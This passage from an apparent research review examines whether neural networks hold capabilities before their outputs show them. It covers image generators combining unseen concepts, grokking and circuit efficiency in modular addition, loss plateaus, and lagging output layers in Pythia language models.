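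In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, a separate group, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), found that incomplete training prompts also harm larger image generators. They trained a diffusion transformer on four combinations of three properties. With complete and exact prompts, it learned to produce all the combinations it hadn't seen. When they left out each property 10% of the time during training, it failed on several of those combinations, even though the test prompts were complete. Replacing exact values with broad labels, such as "red" for a particular hue, made its success less consistent, and combining the two changes caused the most failures.

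Farid and colleagues scored the images that ordinary prompts produced, so their results don't show whether the failing models lacked the capability or had it and could have shown it with a stronger prompt. This limit also applies to their main finding, that MaskGIT, which builds images from a fixed set of tokens, did much worse on unseen combinations than models that predict continuous values.

The diffusion transformer improved gradually on unseen combinations with one image-encoding method and more abruptly with another, although it succeeded with both by the end. A sharp transition may therefore depend partly on the network's design and not only on the concepts it is learning.

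### Women in hats

Naive prompting eventually worked in some of the circle runs, but it never worked reliably in an experiment with photographs. Park and colleagues trained a diffusion model on celebrity faces labelled by gender and by whether the person wore a hat, leaving out women with hats. After 2 million steps, prompts for a woman in a hat still usually produced a woman without one. Interventions on the model's internal vectors did produce women in hats, and their accuracy rose at around step 500,000. A tester using only ordinary prompts could therefore have missed the capability for another 1.5 million steps.

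The evidence was less complete when smiling women were the missing combination. The network's images drifted towards women who weren't smiling and then changed direction, but they still didn't fully match the request after 2 million steps. The researchers report no intervention for this pair of properties.

Park and colleagues also did not report one for a set of shapes that varied in colour, size and background. In one version, two unseen combinations were still wrong after 80,000 steps, although their paths had turned sharply. They take the turns as a sign that the capability to change the background had already emerged. That is plausible given the circle results, but a turn shows only that the output has started to change in a new direction. Confirming the capability would require a method that produces the missing images.

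### What the help might be supplying

Exaggerated prompts are the least vulnerable to the objection that the interventions may have supplied the ability to draw small blue circles rather than revealed it. The numbers (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) specify a strong blue but contain no information about how to draw a small circle in that colour. The intervention on *h* adds little more information, since it amplifies "blue" and reduces "large".

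The transplant result is harder to interpret because the module came from the end of a run. It had trained for about 14,000 steps more than the network at step 6,000 and may have learned something the earlier network lacked. A successful transplant shows that the rest of the network could already draw small blue circles when it received suitable vectors, but the earlier checkpoint may not have been able to draw them without the new module.

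Park and colleagues can reply that none of the interventions worked before the turn. If an intervention had supplied the whole capability, it should have worked at step 4,000 as well as at step 6,000. This is a good reply for exaggerated prompts, which were the same at every checkpoint. It is weaker for the transplant, because the final module had learned to work with the final network and might fail in an early network only because the two are incompatible.

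Failure before the turn is also limited evidence that the capability was absent, because all the methods tried changed or strengthened the prompt, its embedding or its influence on the image. None trained the early checkpoint further. Training it on a few examples of small blue circles might have brought out an existing capability sooner, or might have taught the model a new one.

Whether a capability counts as hidden depends on which prompts a tester considers ordinary, because an exaggerated prompt is still a prompt. If the standard test had included strong blues, small blue circles would have appeared at step 6,000 in every run, and nobody would have called the capability hidden. The circle results therefore show that two sets of prompts begin to work at different times. The women in hats are a somewhat different case, because those prompts used on–off labels, so an ordinary user had no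 obvious stronger version of "hat" to try. The researchers had to change the model's internal vectors to get the images.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their shapes are much simpler than most real concepts, which can be nested or describe relations between objects. They found that simple exaggeration could help Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used image generator, combine concepts, but they present this as a demonstration and don't trace when the capability formed.

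### The order in language models

Studies of language models have not consistently found that interventions work before ordinary prompts do. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in CrystalCoder, a model with about 7 billion parameters. They briefly trained each checkpoint they studied on dialogue so that it could respond to requests, then looked for a direction in its hidden states that separated angry situations, such as someone cutting into a queue, from situations involving other emotions. Adding that direction had no notable effect on the anger in the model's replies until about 68% of the way through pretraining, by which time the model could already express anger when prompted.

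Steering towards anger and fear began to work earlier in pretraining than steering towards sadness, surprise or disgust. Until about 48% of the way through pretraining, the direction the researchers extracted for anger looked like noise, so adding it was unlikely to help. An intervention may therefore fail because researchers haven't found a usable direction, even when the model has the capability.

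ChatGPT rated the anger in each reply on a scale set by a reply from the fully trained model, and She and colleagues note that such ratings make it hard to tell exactly when the change happened. Their model had also learned about anger from a vast amount of text in which people express it, so the study doesn't test whether an intervention can bring out a combination absent from the training data, as the small blue circle was for the circle networks.

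In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested Pythia language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At every size, a probe could read the correct answer from the hidden states almost perfectly by step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint tested. The models' own answers improved later. Xun scored these answers by the chance that a model would rank a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. The largest model started at 0.524 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint, step 143,000.

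In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, steering along the probe's direction had no clearer effect than steering along random directions. It made the answers worse in four early cases and better in one. Ordinary answers improved a great deal while this kind of steering remained ineffective, which again differs from what happened with the circles.

However, Xun changed only one layer at a time, and in the two largest models even the largest effect was smaller than the measurement noise. Stronger interventions within the range tested didn't help, though changing several layers at once might have. The probe's early success is also hard to interpret, because Xun's checkpoints didn't include an untrained network.

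Transplants between checkpoints have worked in language models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested small Pythia models on tasks that included continuing a repeated list of numbers. For each model, they found the first checkpoint that gave the right next token. They recorded how its attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens, distributed their attention over the prompt. They then imposed the patterns of up to 16 heads on the previous checkpoint. This raised the probability of the right answer and recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints.

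This resembles the transplant of the embedding module, but Baherwani and colleagues draw a different conclusion, that the earlier checkpoint lacked the attention patterns and that learning them was the bottleneck. To continue a repeated list, a model has to find the number that came next the first time, and the imposed pattern can direct it to that number. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by how much each helped on the prompt in question. The earlier checkpoint could evidently use the information once it had the right pattern, but the transplant may have supplied the hardest part of the task.

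The language models studied by He and colleagues are a closer parallel to the circle networks, because they represented a distinction before they expressed it. But their delay came from the readout at the end of the network, while Park and colleagues trace the delay they found to how the network handles its prompt.

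## Generalising solutions that grow while another solution controls the output

The image generators failed on small blue circles because of how they handled the prompt. In grokking, a network succeeds on new examples only after a long delay. During that delay, a worse solution can have more influence on the output than a good one that is already forming.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported the delay between overfitting and generalisation. They trained networks on small datasets generated by fixed rules and continued training long after the networks had overfitted. In some cases, accuracy on unseen examples then rose from chance to perfect. Smaller training sets required more training before this happened.

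In the same year, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) examined a similar jump on a task called *sparse parity*. The input is a string of bits, and the answer depends on whether a few of them contain an odd number of 1s. The network has to learn which bits matter. With three relevant bits out of 40, there are 9,880 possible sets. The paper's analysis shows that training gradually strengthens the right solution, although neither the loss nor the error rate reveals this progress. This rules out the possibility that the network succeeds suddenly because it finds the right set by luck.

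Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, looked for such hidden progress in a one-layer transformer that learned to add modulo 113, where 70 + 60 gives 17. The network received two numbers and an equals sign and had to output the answer. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers. Accuracy on these pairs quickly reached 100%. Accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100%.

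### Addition by rotation

The trained network treats each number as a position on a circle. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, it turns the number *a* into the angle 2π*ka*/113 and represents that angle by its cosine and sine. The attention and later layers combine these values for *a* and *b* into the cosine and sine of the angle for *a* + *b*, using identities such as:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

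The last step adds a multiple of this term to the logit of every possible answer *c*:

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

The term equals 1 when *c* is the correct sum and is smaller for every other answer. But a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. With *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is just short of a full turn of 113. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

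The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the logits had been making the network's predictions slightly worse overall.

### Looking for the method at earlier checkpoints

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they could search for it in earlier checkpoints. They used two *progress measures*, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden jump in performance. *Restricted loss* is the loss calculated from only the parts of the logits that belong to the trigonometric method, and it falls as the method improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs with the five frequencies removed. It rises as the network comes to rely on the trigonometric method for answers it had memorised.

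During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training answers. Training loss and excluded loss fell together, while restricted loss stayed high. From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, training loss and test loss barely changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was building the trigonometric method and increasingly using it to answer the training examples. Test loss dropped only after epoch 9,400, as *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, removed the memorised answers.

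Restricted loss is an imperfect measure of what the network can do with an unseen pair. The filter takes in the logits for all 12,769 pairs, including the training pairs, and keeps only patterns that depend on *a* + *b*. A memorised answer to 70 + 60 could therefore improve the filtered answer to 71 + 59, which has the same sum. This effect probably explains little of the later fall in restricted loss, which stayed high while the network was memorising. The measure also depends on five frequencies that the researchers identified from the finished network, and they could not use it to predict when the jump would come.

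### How one solution can outweigh another

A *circuit* is a mechanism inside a network that carries out a particular computation. Suppose a network trained to add numbers modulo 113 has a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, and its logits are the sum of their contributions. It is given 70 and 60, a pair it never saw in training. The memorising circuit adds 5 to the logit of 40, which is wrong, and the generalising circuit adds 2 to the logit of 17, which is right. The logits of the other 111 answers stay at zero, so the network outputs 40. On training pairs, both circuits add to the logit of the right answer, bringing it to 7.

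The table follows these contributions as training continues.

| Memorising circuit adds | Generalising circuit adds | Probability of the right answer, training pair | Probability of the right answer, unseen pair | Top answer, unseen pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 91% | 3% | Wrong |
| 5 | 4 | 99% | 17% | Wrong |
| 4 | 5 | 99% | 47% | Right |
| 1 | 8 | 99% | 96% | Right |

The generalising circuit's contribution doubles between the first two rows, but the network still answers 40. Moving one logit from the memorising circuit to the generalising circuit then changes the answer. This change is not visible on the training pairs, where the total for the right answer is 9 both before and after.

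Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why training keeps shifting a network from a memorising circuit to a generalising one after every training answer is already right. Larger logits for right answers still lower the loss, but they require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The paper calls a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits with small weights. Suppose each unit of logit adds three units of penalty when the memorising circuit produces it, but only one when the generalising circuit does. Shifting one unit of logit from the first circuit to the second leaves the training answers unchanged and reduces the penalty by two units. Training therefore strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other.

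For generalisation to be delayed, the generalising circuit must be slower to learn as well as more efficient, so that the memorising one dominates at first. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation, using two fixed tables of answers in place of the circuits and training only how strongly each table counted. Grokking occurred only when the generalising table was both more efficient and slower to gain strength. Test loss never fell when that table was less efficient, and it fell right away when both tables could gain strength equally fast.

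### What the efficiency theory predicted

A memorising circuit has to store something new for nearly every extra training example, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows, meaning that it needs larger weights to reach the same logits. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer to the extra examples, so its efficiency should stay the same. Varma and colleagues confirmed both predictions on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same logits when the dataset was larger, while networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric method did not.

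Below some critical dataset size, memorising should therefore be the more efficient solution. To test this, the researchers trained a network on every pair until it added perfectly, then continued training on a small subset of the same pairs. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero, even though nothing in the subset contradicted what the network had learned. The researchers call this *ungrokking*. As they had predicted, the dataset size at which it happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. According to the theory, the generalising circuit itself weakens, so the network isn't just hiding an intact ability to add.

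Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both, though the theory does not require it. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly ended up with a mixture. One of them settled at 83% accuracy on unseen pairs, long after it had fitted the training set.

The theory's biggest gap is that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular arithmetic did not grok without weight decay or some other penalty on complicated solutions. But other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, and in one case the overall size of the weights increased during the jump in test accuracy. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favours the generalising circuit, though less strongly than weight decay does, which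 would also explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker.

### Whether the hidden features change early

Researchers now disagree about what happens inside the network before test accuracy rises. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that grokking is a transition from *lazy* to *rich* training. In the lazy phase, the network's features stay close to their random starting point, and the network fits the training data mostly through its readout. The features reorganise to suit the task only in the rich phase, when the network begins to generalise.

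In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested a strict version of this account by tracking the last hidden states and the readout separately. They projected the hidden states onto a few random directions and checked whether a linear classifier could still separate inputs with different answers. The *critical dimension* is the smallest number of directions at which the classifier succeeds at least half the time. A lower critical dimension means that the hidden states separate the answers more cleanly.

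In transformers and simpler networks trained on modular addition, sparse parity and the combination of two reorderings of five objects, the critical dimension fell gradually in every case. Roughly 20% to 80% of the fall for training inputs, and 5% to 50% for test inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise. The features were therefore changing during the plateau, whereas the strict lazy-to-rich account requires them to stay frozen. A looser version of that account would still be a fair description of the cases where only 5% of the fall for test inputs came early.

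Meanwhile, the readout was adapting to the training data. Chou and colleagues estimated how fast a new readout would start to improve if it were trained from zero on the current hidden states. During the plateau, the estimate was much higher for training inputs than for test inputs, so the readout was learning in a direction that suited the examples it had seen. The difference faded as the networks grokked and was much smaller in comparison networks that never showed a delay. Most of those networks also had more training data, and several had different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't show that the readout caused the delay.

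Chou and colleagues used the same measurements to reject an earlier example. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and attributed it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. To reproduce their image example, which used the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, Chou and colleagues multiplied the starting weights by six and trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images.

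This network's hidden states got worse before test accuracy rose, as measured by a linear probe's falling accuracy and a rising critical dimension. Test accuracy ended at around 80%, while an older method, the support vector machine, can reach nearly 98% on these digits. With ordinary starting weights and 10,000 images, the delay disappeared. Chou and colleagues conclude that it was an artefact of the training recipe, in which the readout overfitted while the hidden states deteriorated. If they are right, a late rise in test accuracy doesn't by itself show that a good solution had been growing unseen. They did not re-examine the language or molecule examples.

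### Replacing the readout during the plateau

A more direct test is to fit a better readout to the network's hidden states and see whether they already support the right answers. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) did this in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, using networks with one hidden layer trained on addition modulo 31 with 768 of the 961 pairs. At various points in training, they fitted a separate readout to the current hidden states, using only the training pairs, and tested it on the other 193. They never installed this readout in the network, so it could not affect training.

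In all 20 runs, the refitted readout first reached 90% accuracy at update 6,500. The networks' own readouts first passed 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665, more than 3,000 updates later. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a period the researchers had chosen in advance, training loss varied by less than 8% in each run and every training answer stayed correct. The loss could stay almost flat because, once an answer is right, the loss depends only on how confident the network is.

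Unlike many probes, the refitted readout learned only from the network's training pairs. The hidden states at update 6,500 evidently contained enough information for a readout trained on those pairs to generalise, though the network's own readout did not yet do so.

It is unclear how common this is. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found their settings through an extensive search. They also used an unusual optimiser that takes steps of fixed length, so the weights can keep moving when the loss is nearly flat. In transformers trained on addition modulo 113, the refitted readout did worse than the network's own readout and reached 50% accuracy a median of 1,200 updates later.

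The refitted readout was ahead of the transformer's own output only when the researchers limited it to the eight frequencies that were strongest on the training pairs. It then reached 50% about 700 updates before the network did. But they got about the same lead by applying this filter to the network's own logits, without replacing the readout. The filter helped by removing memorised contributions, so memorised terms seem to have outweighed a usable solution in the transformer, much as in the table above. In the one-layer networks, a better readout of the hidden states was enough to produce a lead.

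### Whether progress measures give advance warning

A progress measure would be more useful if it could reveal a coming jump in performance on a task it was not designed for. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted the measures of Nanda and colleagues and of Barak to a new task. A network received two numbers from 0 to 47 and had to decide whether they had the same parity (both even or both odd).

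The measures gave almost no warning in the four runs that Lin and Wang examined. Restricted loss stayed at chance level for nearly all of the plateau, which lasted thousands of epochs, and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. The feature for matching parity grew only around the time of the jump. The weights' distance from their starting values levelled off early.

Something useful may still have been forming. The network could have first learned to identify whether each number was even or odd, and only later learned to compare the two. Restricted loss and the reported feature measure both measured the finished comparison, so they would have missed the first step. Still, the result shows that a measure that predicts generalisation thousands of epochs ahead on modular addition can be nearly useless on another simple task.

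Lin and Wang did find an earlier change by disturbing the training. They restarted training from many points on the plateau, raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, and then returned it to its original value. Early in the plateau, the size of the weight decay change had no consistent relationship with when the network later generalised. In one example run, this changed between about epoch 5,000 and epoch 5,500. From then on, larger increases in weight decay made the network generalise sooner, and larger decreases made it generalise later. This pattern was in place roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%. Lin and Wang saw the same pattern emerge on sparse parity and modular addition.

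This is impractical as a warning system because the example run required 3,310 altered copies, each trained until it generalised. The response shows that weight decay had begun to determine the speed of training, but it does not reveal a partly built solution. The result also complicates explanations based on the overall size of the weights, because that size stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau while the response changed. Lin and Wang chose runs with a long plateau and a sharp jump, and only 105 of the 1,000 they screened qualified, so other runs may behave differently.

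### Plateaus without memorisation

Grokking involves a fixed training set that the network can memorise. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) prevented memorisation by giving small transformers new examples at every step. The loss still stayed nearly flat for a while, then suddenly dropped.

In the main task, the network reads 16 numbers and has to output 16 more. The first output is a copy of the first input, and each later output is the sum, modulo 17, of the input at the same position and the one before it. If the input begins 3, 5, 16, the output should begin 3, 8, 4. During the plateau, the network had learned a *partial solution*, which copied the first number correctly but got most of the rest wrong. On another task, adding numbers with up to four digits, the partial solution correctly predicted the sum's leading digit, which is always 0 or 1.

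The rest of the output was mostly repetition. After about 50 training steps, about 80% of the numbers the network produced were the same as the number that followed. Its hidden states at different positions had also become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Transformers seem to learn repetition easily. When Gopalani and Hu trained one to repeat the first number, the loss had no noticeable plateau.

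To do the original task, the network has to attend to the two numbers it needs for each sum. The share of attention on the right positions rose notably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was barely falling. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on those positions by 10 from the start of training, the network learned sooner, and the similarity of its hidden states peaked at about 0.6. When they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2 during training, the plateau and the repetition lasted longer.

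When they also copied the attention and embedding weights from a trained network into a new one, kept them fixed and trained the rest from scratch, the plateau disappeared. It made little difference when they instead fixed the final values of the embeddings and readout, or of the layers that process each position after attention. Slow learning of attention was therefore a major cause of the plateau in these small networks.

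Large language models go through a similar stage very early in pretraining. In OLMo-2 7B, the average similarity between hidden states fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Early Pythia checkpoints answered many questions by repeating a single token, such as a line break. Gopalani and Hu did not alter the attention in these models, so the cause may be different. However, Baherwani and colleagues found that attention patterns were the bottleneck for some later abilities of small Pythia models.

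### Whether a half-built circuit is a capability

In the first row of the table, the network answers 70 + 60 wrongly, but the generalising circuit alone would give the right answer, 17, a probability of about 6% and every other answer less than 1%. If the same were true of most unseen pairs, the network would have a latent capability to add under the Codex condition about model surgery. It would not have one under the orthodox definition, because the network accepts only two numbers and an equals sign, so the question cannot be reworded to avoid the memorised answers.

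The surgery condition seems the better guide here, provided that the surgery does not supply the method. Nanda and colleagues' filter selects five of 56 distinct frequencies. There are about 3.8 million ways to do that, so the choice supplies about 22 bits of information, while a list of the answers to all the unseen pairs would take about 60,000 bits. But the filter also builds in the fact that the answer depends only on *a* + *b*, which is a large part of what the network has to learn. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's refitted readout is better evidence in this respect, because it was fitted using only the training pairs and the network's hidden states.

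A circuit can also be too incomplete to work reliably even after competing solutions are removed. Suppose a network has learned only frequency 14. The right answer still has the highest score, but the answer that is 8 too high scores less than 0.2% lower, so a tiny disturbance elsewhere in the network could reverse their order. The network has part of a method for adding, but it cannot yet add reliably. The gap widens as it learns more frequencies, and whether it has the capability depends on how often the right answer scores highest once the memorised contributions are removed.

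The transformers on Gopalani and Hu's plateaus are a weaker case. Better attention made them learn faster, but their other parts still had to train before they could do the task. The experiments therefore show what delayed learning, but not that a checkpoint on the plateau could already compute the sums. Those checkpoints could copy the first number, but this capability was not latent, because scoring the first output separately would have revealed it.

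## Output layers that lag behind the internal representation

In some grokking networks, researchers refitted an output layer to the hidden states, and it could answer unseen sums before the network's own output layer could. Language models can show a similar lag early in pretraining, while their output layers are still learning.

### Three ways for a logit to change

Suppose that between two checkpoints the last hidden state *h* changes by Δ*h* and a token's row *w* changes by Δ*w*. The token's logit, *h* · *w*, then changes by:

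Δ*h* · *w* + *h* · Δ*w* + Δ*h* · Δ*w*

The first term is the effect of changing only the hidden state, and the second is the effect of changing only the row. The third appears only when both change.

Suppose the hidden state after "The keys to the cabinet" is (1, 2), where the second number is 2 for a plural subject and −2 for a singular one.

| | Row for "are" | Row for "is" | Logit of "are" | Logit of "is" |
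|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early readout | (1, 0) | (1.2, 0) | 1 | 1.2 |
| Later readout | (1, 0.5) | (1.2, −0.5) | 2 | 0.2 |

The higher-scoring word changes from "is" under the early readout to "are" under the later one. The hidden state has not changed, so the first and third terms are zero. The second term is (1, 2) · (0, 0.5) = 1 for "are" and −1 for "is".

With a singular subject, the hidden state is (1, −2). The early readout gives the same logits as before, 1 and 1.2, because its rows give the second number zero weight. The readout therefore picks "is" every time and gets half of a balanced test right. A linear probe that checks the sign of the second number gets every example right.

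If the plural hidden state also moves to (1, 3), the later readout gives "are" a logit of 2.5 instead of 2. The extra 0.5 comes entirely from the third term. With the early row, the same improvement in the hidden state would not have changed the output.

### Availability and native expression

He and colleagues call information *available* once a linear probe can decode it from the last hidden state, and *natively expressed* once the model's own readout scores the right answer above the alternatives. To find out what separates the two, they use *readout swaps*, which combine the hidden states of one checkpoint with the readout of another.

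The example "The keys to the cabinet" was one of 320 similar prompts given to Pythia-1B at training step 1,000 of 143,000. The step-1,000 readout chose the right verb for 80.0% of them, and the final readout, applied to the same hidden states, chose it for 92.5%. The final readout had 142,000 more steps of training, but it applies the same rows to every prompt, so the information about whether a particular subject was singular or plural had to come from the hidden states.

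Rotating the whole final readout to match the early one as closely as possible reduced accuracy to 56.6%. A rotation preserves the rows' lengths and the angles between them, so the earlier improvement depended on how the final readout as a whole was oriented towards the hidden states, rather than on a better arrangement of the rows relative to one another.

In the larger Pythia-6.9B, the readout explains only part of the delay. At step 512, when a probe could already identify the subject's number almost perfectly, the researchers tried the readouts of the other intermediate checkpoints on the same hidden states, and even the best performed at chance. Yet by step 1,000 the model was choosing the verb well with its own readout. Since that readout had failed on the step-512 hidden states, the hidden states must also have changed. At step 512, they encoded the subject's number along a direction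 that none of these readouts used.

Swapping the readout helped more with ordinary next-token prediction. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, applying Pythia-1B's step-1,000 readout to its earlier hidden states lowered the loss by 1.50 at step 256 and by 0.15 at step 512. But only 2.3% of this text was English, while most of Pythia's training data is English. On the English text alone, the step-1,000 readout raised the step-256 loss by 0.73, and the best swap lowered it by only 0.05. Early in training, the readout limited prediction much more in most of the other languages than in English.

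### When the readout reorganises

To see when the readout itself changes, He and colleagues described each of its rows (one per token) at 32 checkpoints as a combination of a few directions from a shared list. They then measured how much each direction grew during training, how far it rotated and when it peaked. In three Pythia models, six measures of this kind, taken together, were highest between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through pretraining.

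The researchers built 21 versions of the list. Twenty of them gave the same window, and the other gave the one next to it. The evidence is weaker outside Pythia. In OLMo-2-7B, another openly available model, the measures peaked 1% to 3% of the way through the main phase of pretraining, but this could have been a coincidence (p = 0.12).

Around the same time, the rows began to reflect what words mean. The researchers trained probes on the rows themselves to recognise 35 broad categories of word, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy of these probes rose from 50% at the start of training to 87% at the end. All 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000, and accuracy for most of them rose fastest between steps 128 and 1,000.

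Accuracy on grammatical agreement depended mostly on a few directions. He et al. rebuilt the final readout of Pythia-1B from 24,576 directions and applied it to hidden states from training step 1,000, which gave 90.0% accuracy. Removing eight of the directions cut accuracy to 48.7%, while keeping only those eight gave 93.8%.

Researchers often date an ability to the checkpoint at which a model starts answering correctly. If that checkpoint falls inside this early window, the date may partly reflect when the readout became usable.

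### Changing only the readout's learning rate

Comparing checkpoints of one model cannot show that a slow readout delays expression, because everything else in the model changes between checkpoints too. He et al. therefore trained four 31-million-parameter models from the same random initial weights, on the same text in the same order.

In three of the models, the researchers multiplied the readout's learning rate, which controls the size of its training steps, by 0.25, 1 or 4. In the fourth, they kept the multiplier at 1 and halved the warm-up, the opening period in which the learning rate rises to its full value.

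The experiment measured availability by how well a probe could predict which of four frequency classes, from common to rare, the next token would belong to. It measured native expression by how often the model's own top token fell in the right class. The early gap between the two was larger in models whose readout learned more slowly. The gap had closed by step 1,024 in every model except the one with the slowest readout, where it closed by step 2,048.

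Swapping readouts between checkpoints supported the same conclusion. In the model whose readout learned slowest, applying the step-512 readout to the step-256 hidden states lowered the loss by 0.91. In the model whose readout learned fastest, no checkpoint had a lower loss with another checkpoint's readout than with its own. The directions in the readout also peaked earlier when the readout learned faster. The median peak was at step 128 for the slowest of the three multipliers, step 64 for the middle one and step 32 for the fastest. Halving the warm-up did not change that median.

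The first three models differed only in a setting that the researchers chose, so this is causal evidence that the readout's learning rate affects when the gap closes. It does not show that the readout alone is responsible, because the training signal reaches the earlier layers through the readout, so a readout that learns faster also changes the hidden states.

Each model was trained only once, so the variation in timing between runs with different random starting weights is unknown. The readout held about 42% of these models' parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. A coarse property such as word frequency may also behave differently from grammar.

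After 0.27 billion tokens, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 1.20 lower than the standard model's. By the end of training, the losses of all four models were within 0.06 of one another. A team that compared training methods at the earlier point would have favoured the fast readout for an advantage that almost disappeared.

### Probes that are ahead of the answers

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for the same kind of lead on eight simple tasks. Billa trained small transformers on all eight at once and counted a task as acquired when accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints. At the last checkpoint before that, probes on the final layer scored higher than the network's own answers on every task, in all five sizes of network that Billa probed. These are the results for the smallest, which has 405,000 parameters:

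| Task | Network's own answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Copying five digits | 0% | 81% |
| Reversing five digits | 2% | 83% |
| Comparing two numbers | 49% | 94% |
| Parity of six bits | 49% | 87% |
| Sorting five numbers | 34% | 98% |
| Addition | 43% | 75% |
| Remainders after division | 46% | 79% |
| Multiplication | 44% | 76% |

The two columns use different scoring rules. The network had to get the whole answer right, while the probe was scored on each token, which here is a single character. This makes a big difference on parity, where the answer is "ODD" or "EVEN" and the first letter determines the rest. The probe scored 87% on this task, but a probe that guessed the first letter and got the others right would average six letters out of seven, or 86%, without any information about parity.

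Something similar could explain most of the gap on addition. If each digit is right 75% of the time and the errors are independent, a three-digit sum is right 42% of the time, about as often as the network's own answers were. Copying is a better example of the internal representation being ahead of the output. By the same calculation, 81% accuracy per digit would get about 35% of five-digit sequences right, but the network copied none correctly.

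Even there, the lead may have been short, because Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps at this stage and the table shows the last one before the network passed 50%. Billa also warns that probes can score well on some tasks, such as comparing numbers, even on an untrained network. The results also don't show that the readout caused the delay, because these networks use the same weights for the readout and the input embeddings, and Billa did not try other readouts.

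A much larger model shows a wider gap on an unusual task. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences and added a vector to the hidden states of the words in one of them. They then asked the model which sentence had been altered. The text was unchanged, so the model could identify the sentence only by using some trace of the added vector.

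| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.2% | Not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing gives 11.1%, so the early model was exactly at chance while the probe was nearly perfect. But the probe was trained on 288 labelled examples, which the model did not have. A delay in the readout is only one of several possible reasons for the model's failure. It may also not yet have been able to interpret the question.

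In the untrained network, a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 11.3%, so the 37.2% reflects a real trace that attention carries forward even with random weights. In a separate test on three random networks with no question in the prompt, a probe still found the altered sentence 21.5% of the time after 256 more tokens of text.

The accuracy of the model's own answers also depended heavily on the layer where the disturbance began. In the released base model, starting the disturbance at layer 6 instead of layer 0 reduced accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%. Rubin and colleagues chose layer 0 for their main comparison after looking at a range of settings, partly because the released model answered best there. A tester who had tried only layer 6 would have badly underestimated what the model could report.

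### Whether decodable information is a capability

Hidden states contain too much information for every decodable fact to count as a capability. In *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), researchers showed images to vision-language models and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Probes could decode almost everything about the scene from the hidden states, including the sphere's material and the colours of objects not mentioned in the question. Some of this could even be decoded from the highest logits of the one-word answer. The model may not need most of this information to answer yes or no.

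A network may not use information in the layers where it is easiest to read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' hidden states, but patching those states no longer affected the answer. Patching did change the answer in the middle layers, even though probes recovered little about the count there.

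The agreement results from He and colleagues are a stronger case because their probe reads the same hidden state as the readout. A researcher could in principle build the probe into the model by changing the readout's rows for "are" and "is" and adding a constant to one logit. The model would then choose between the two verbs as well as the probe does. Such model surgery counts as evidence of a capability under the Codex conditions if it doesn't supply the capability itself.

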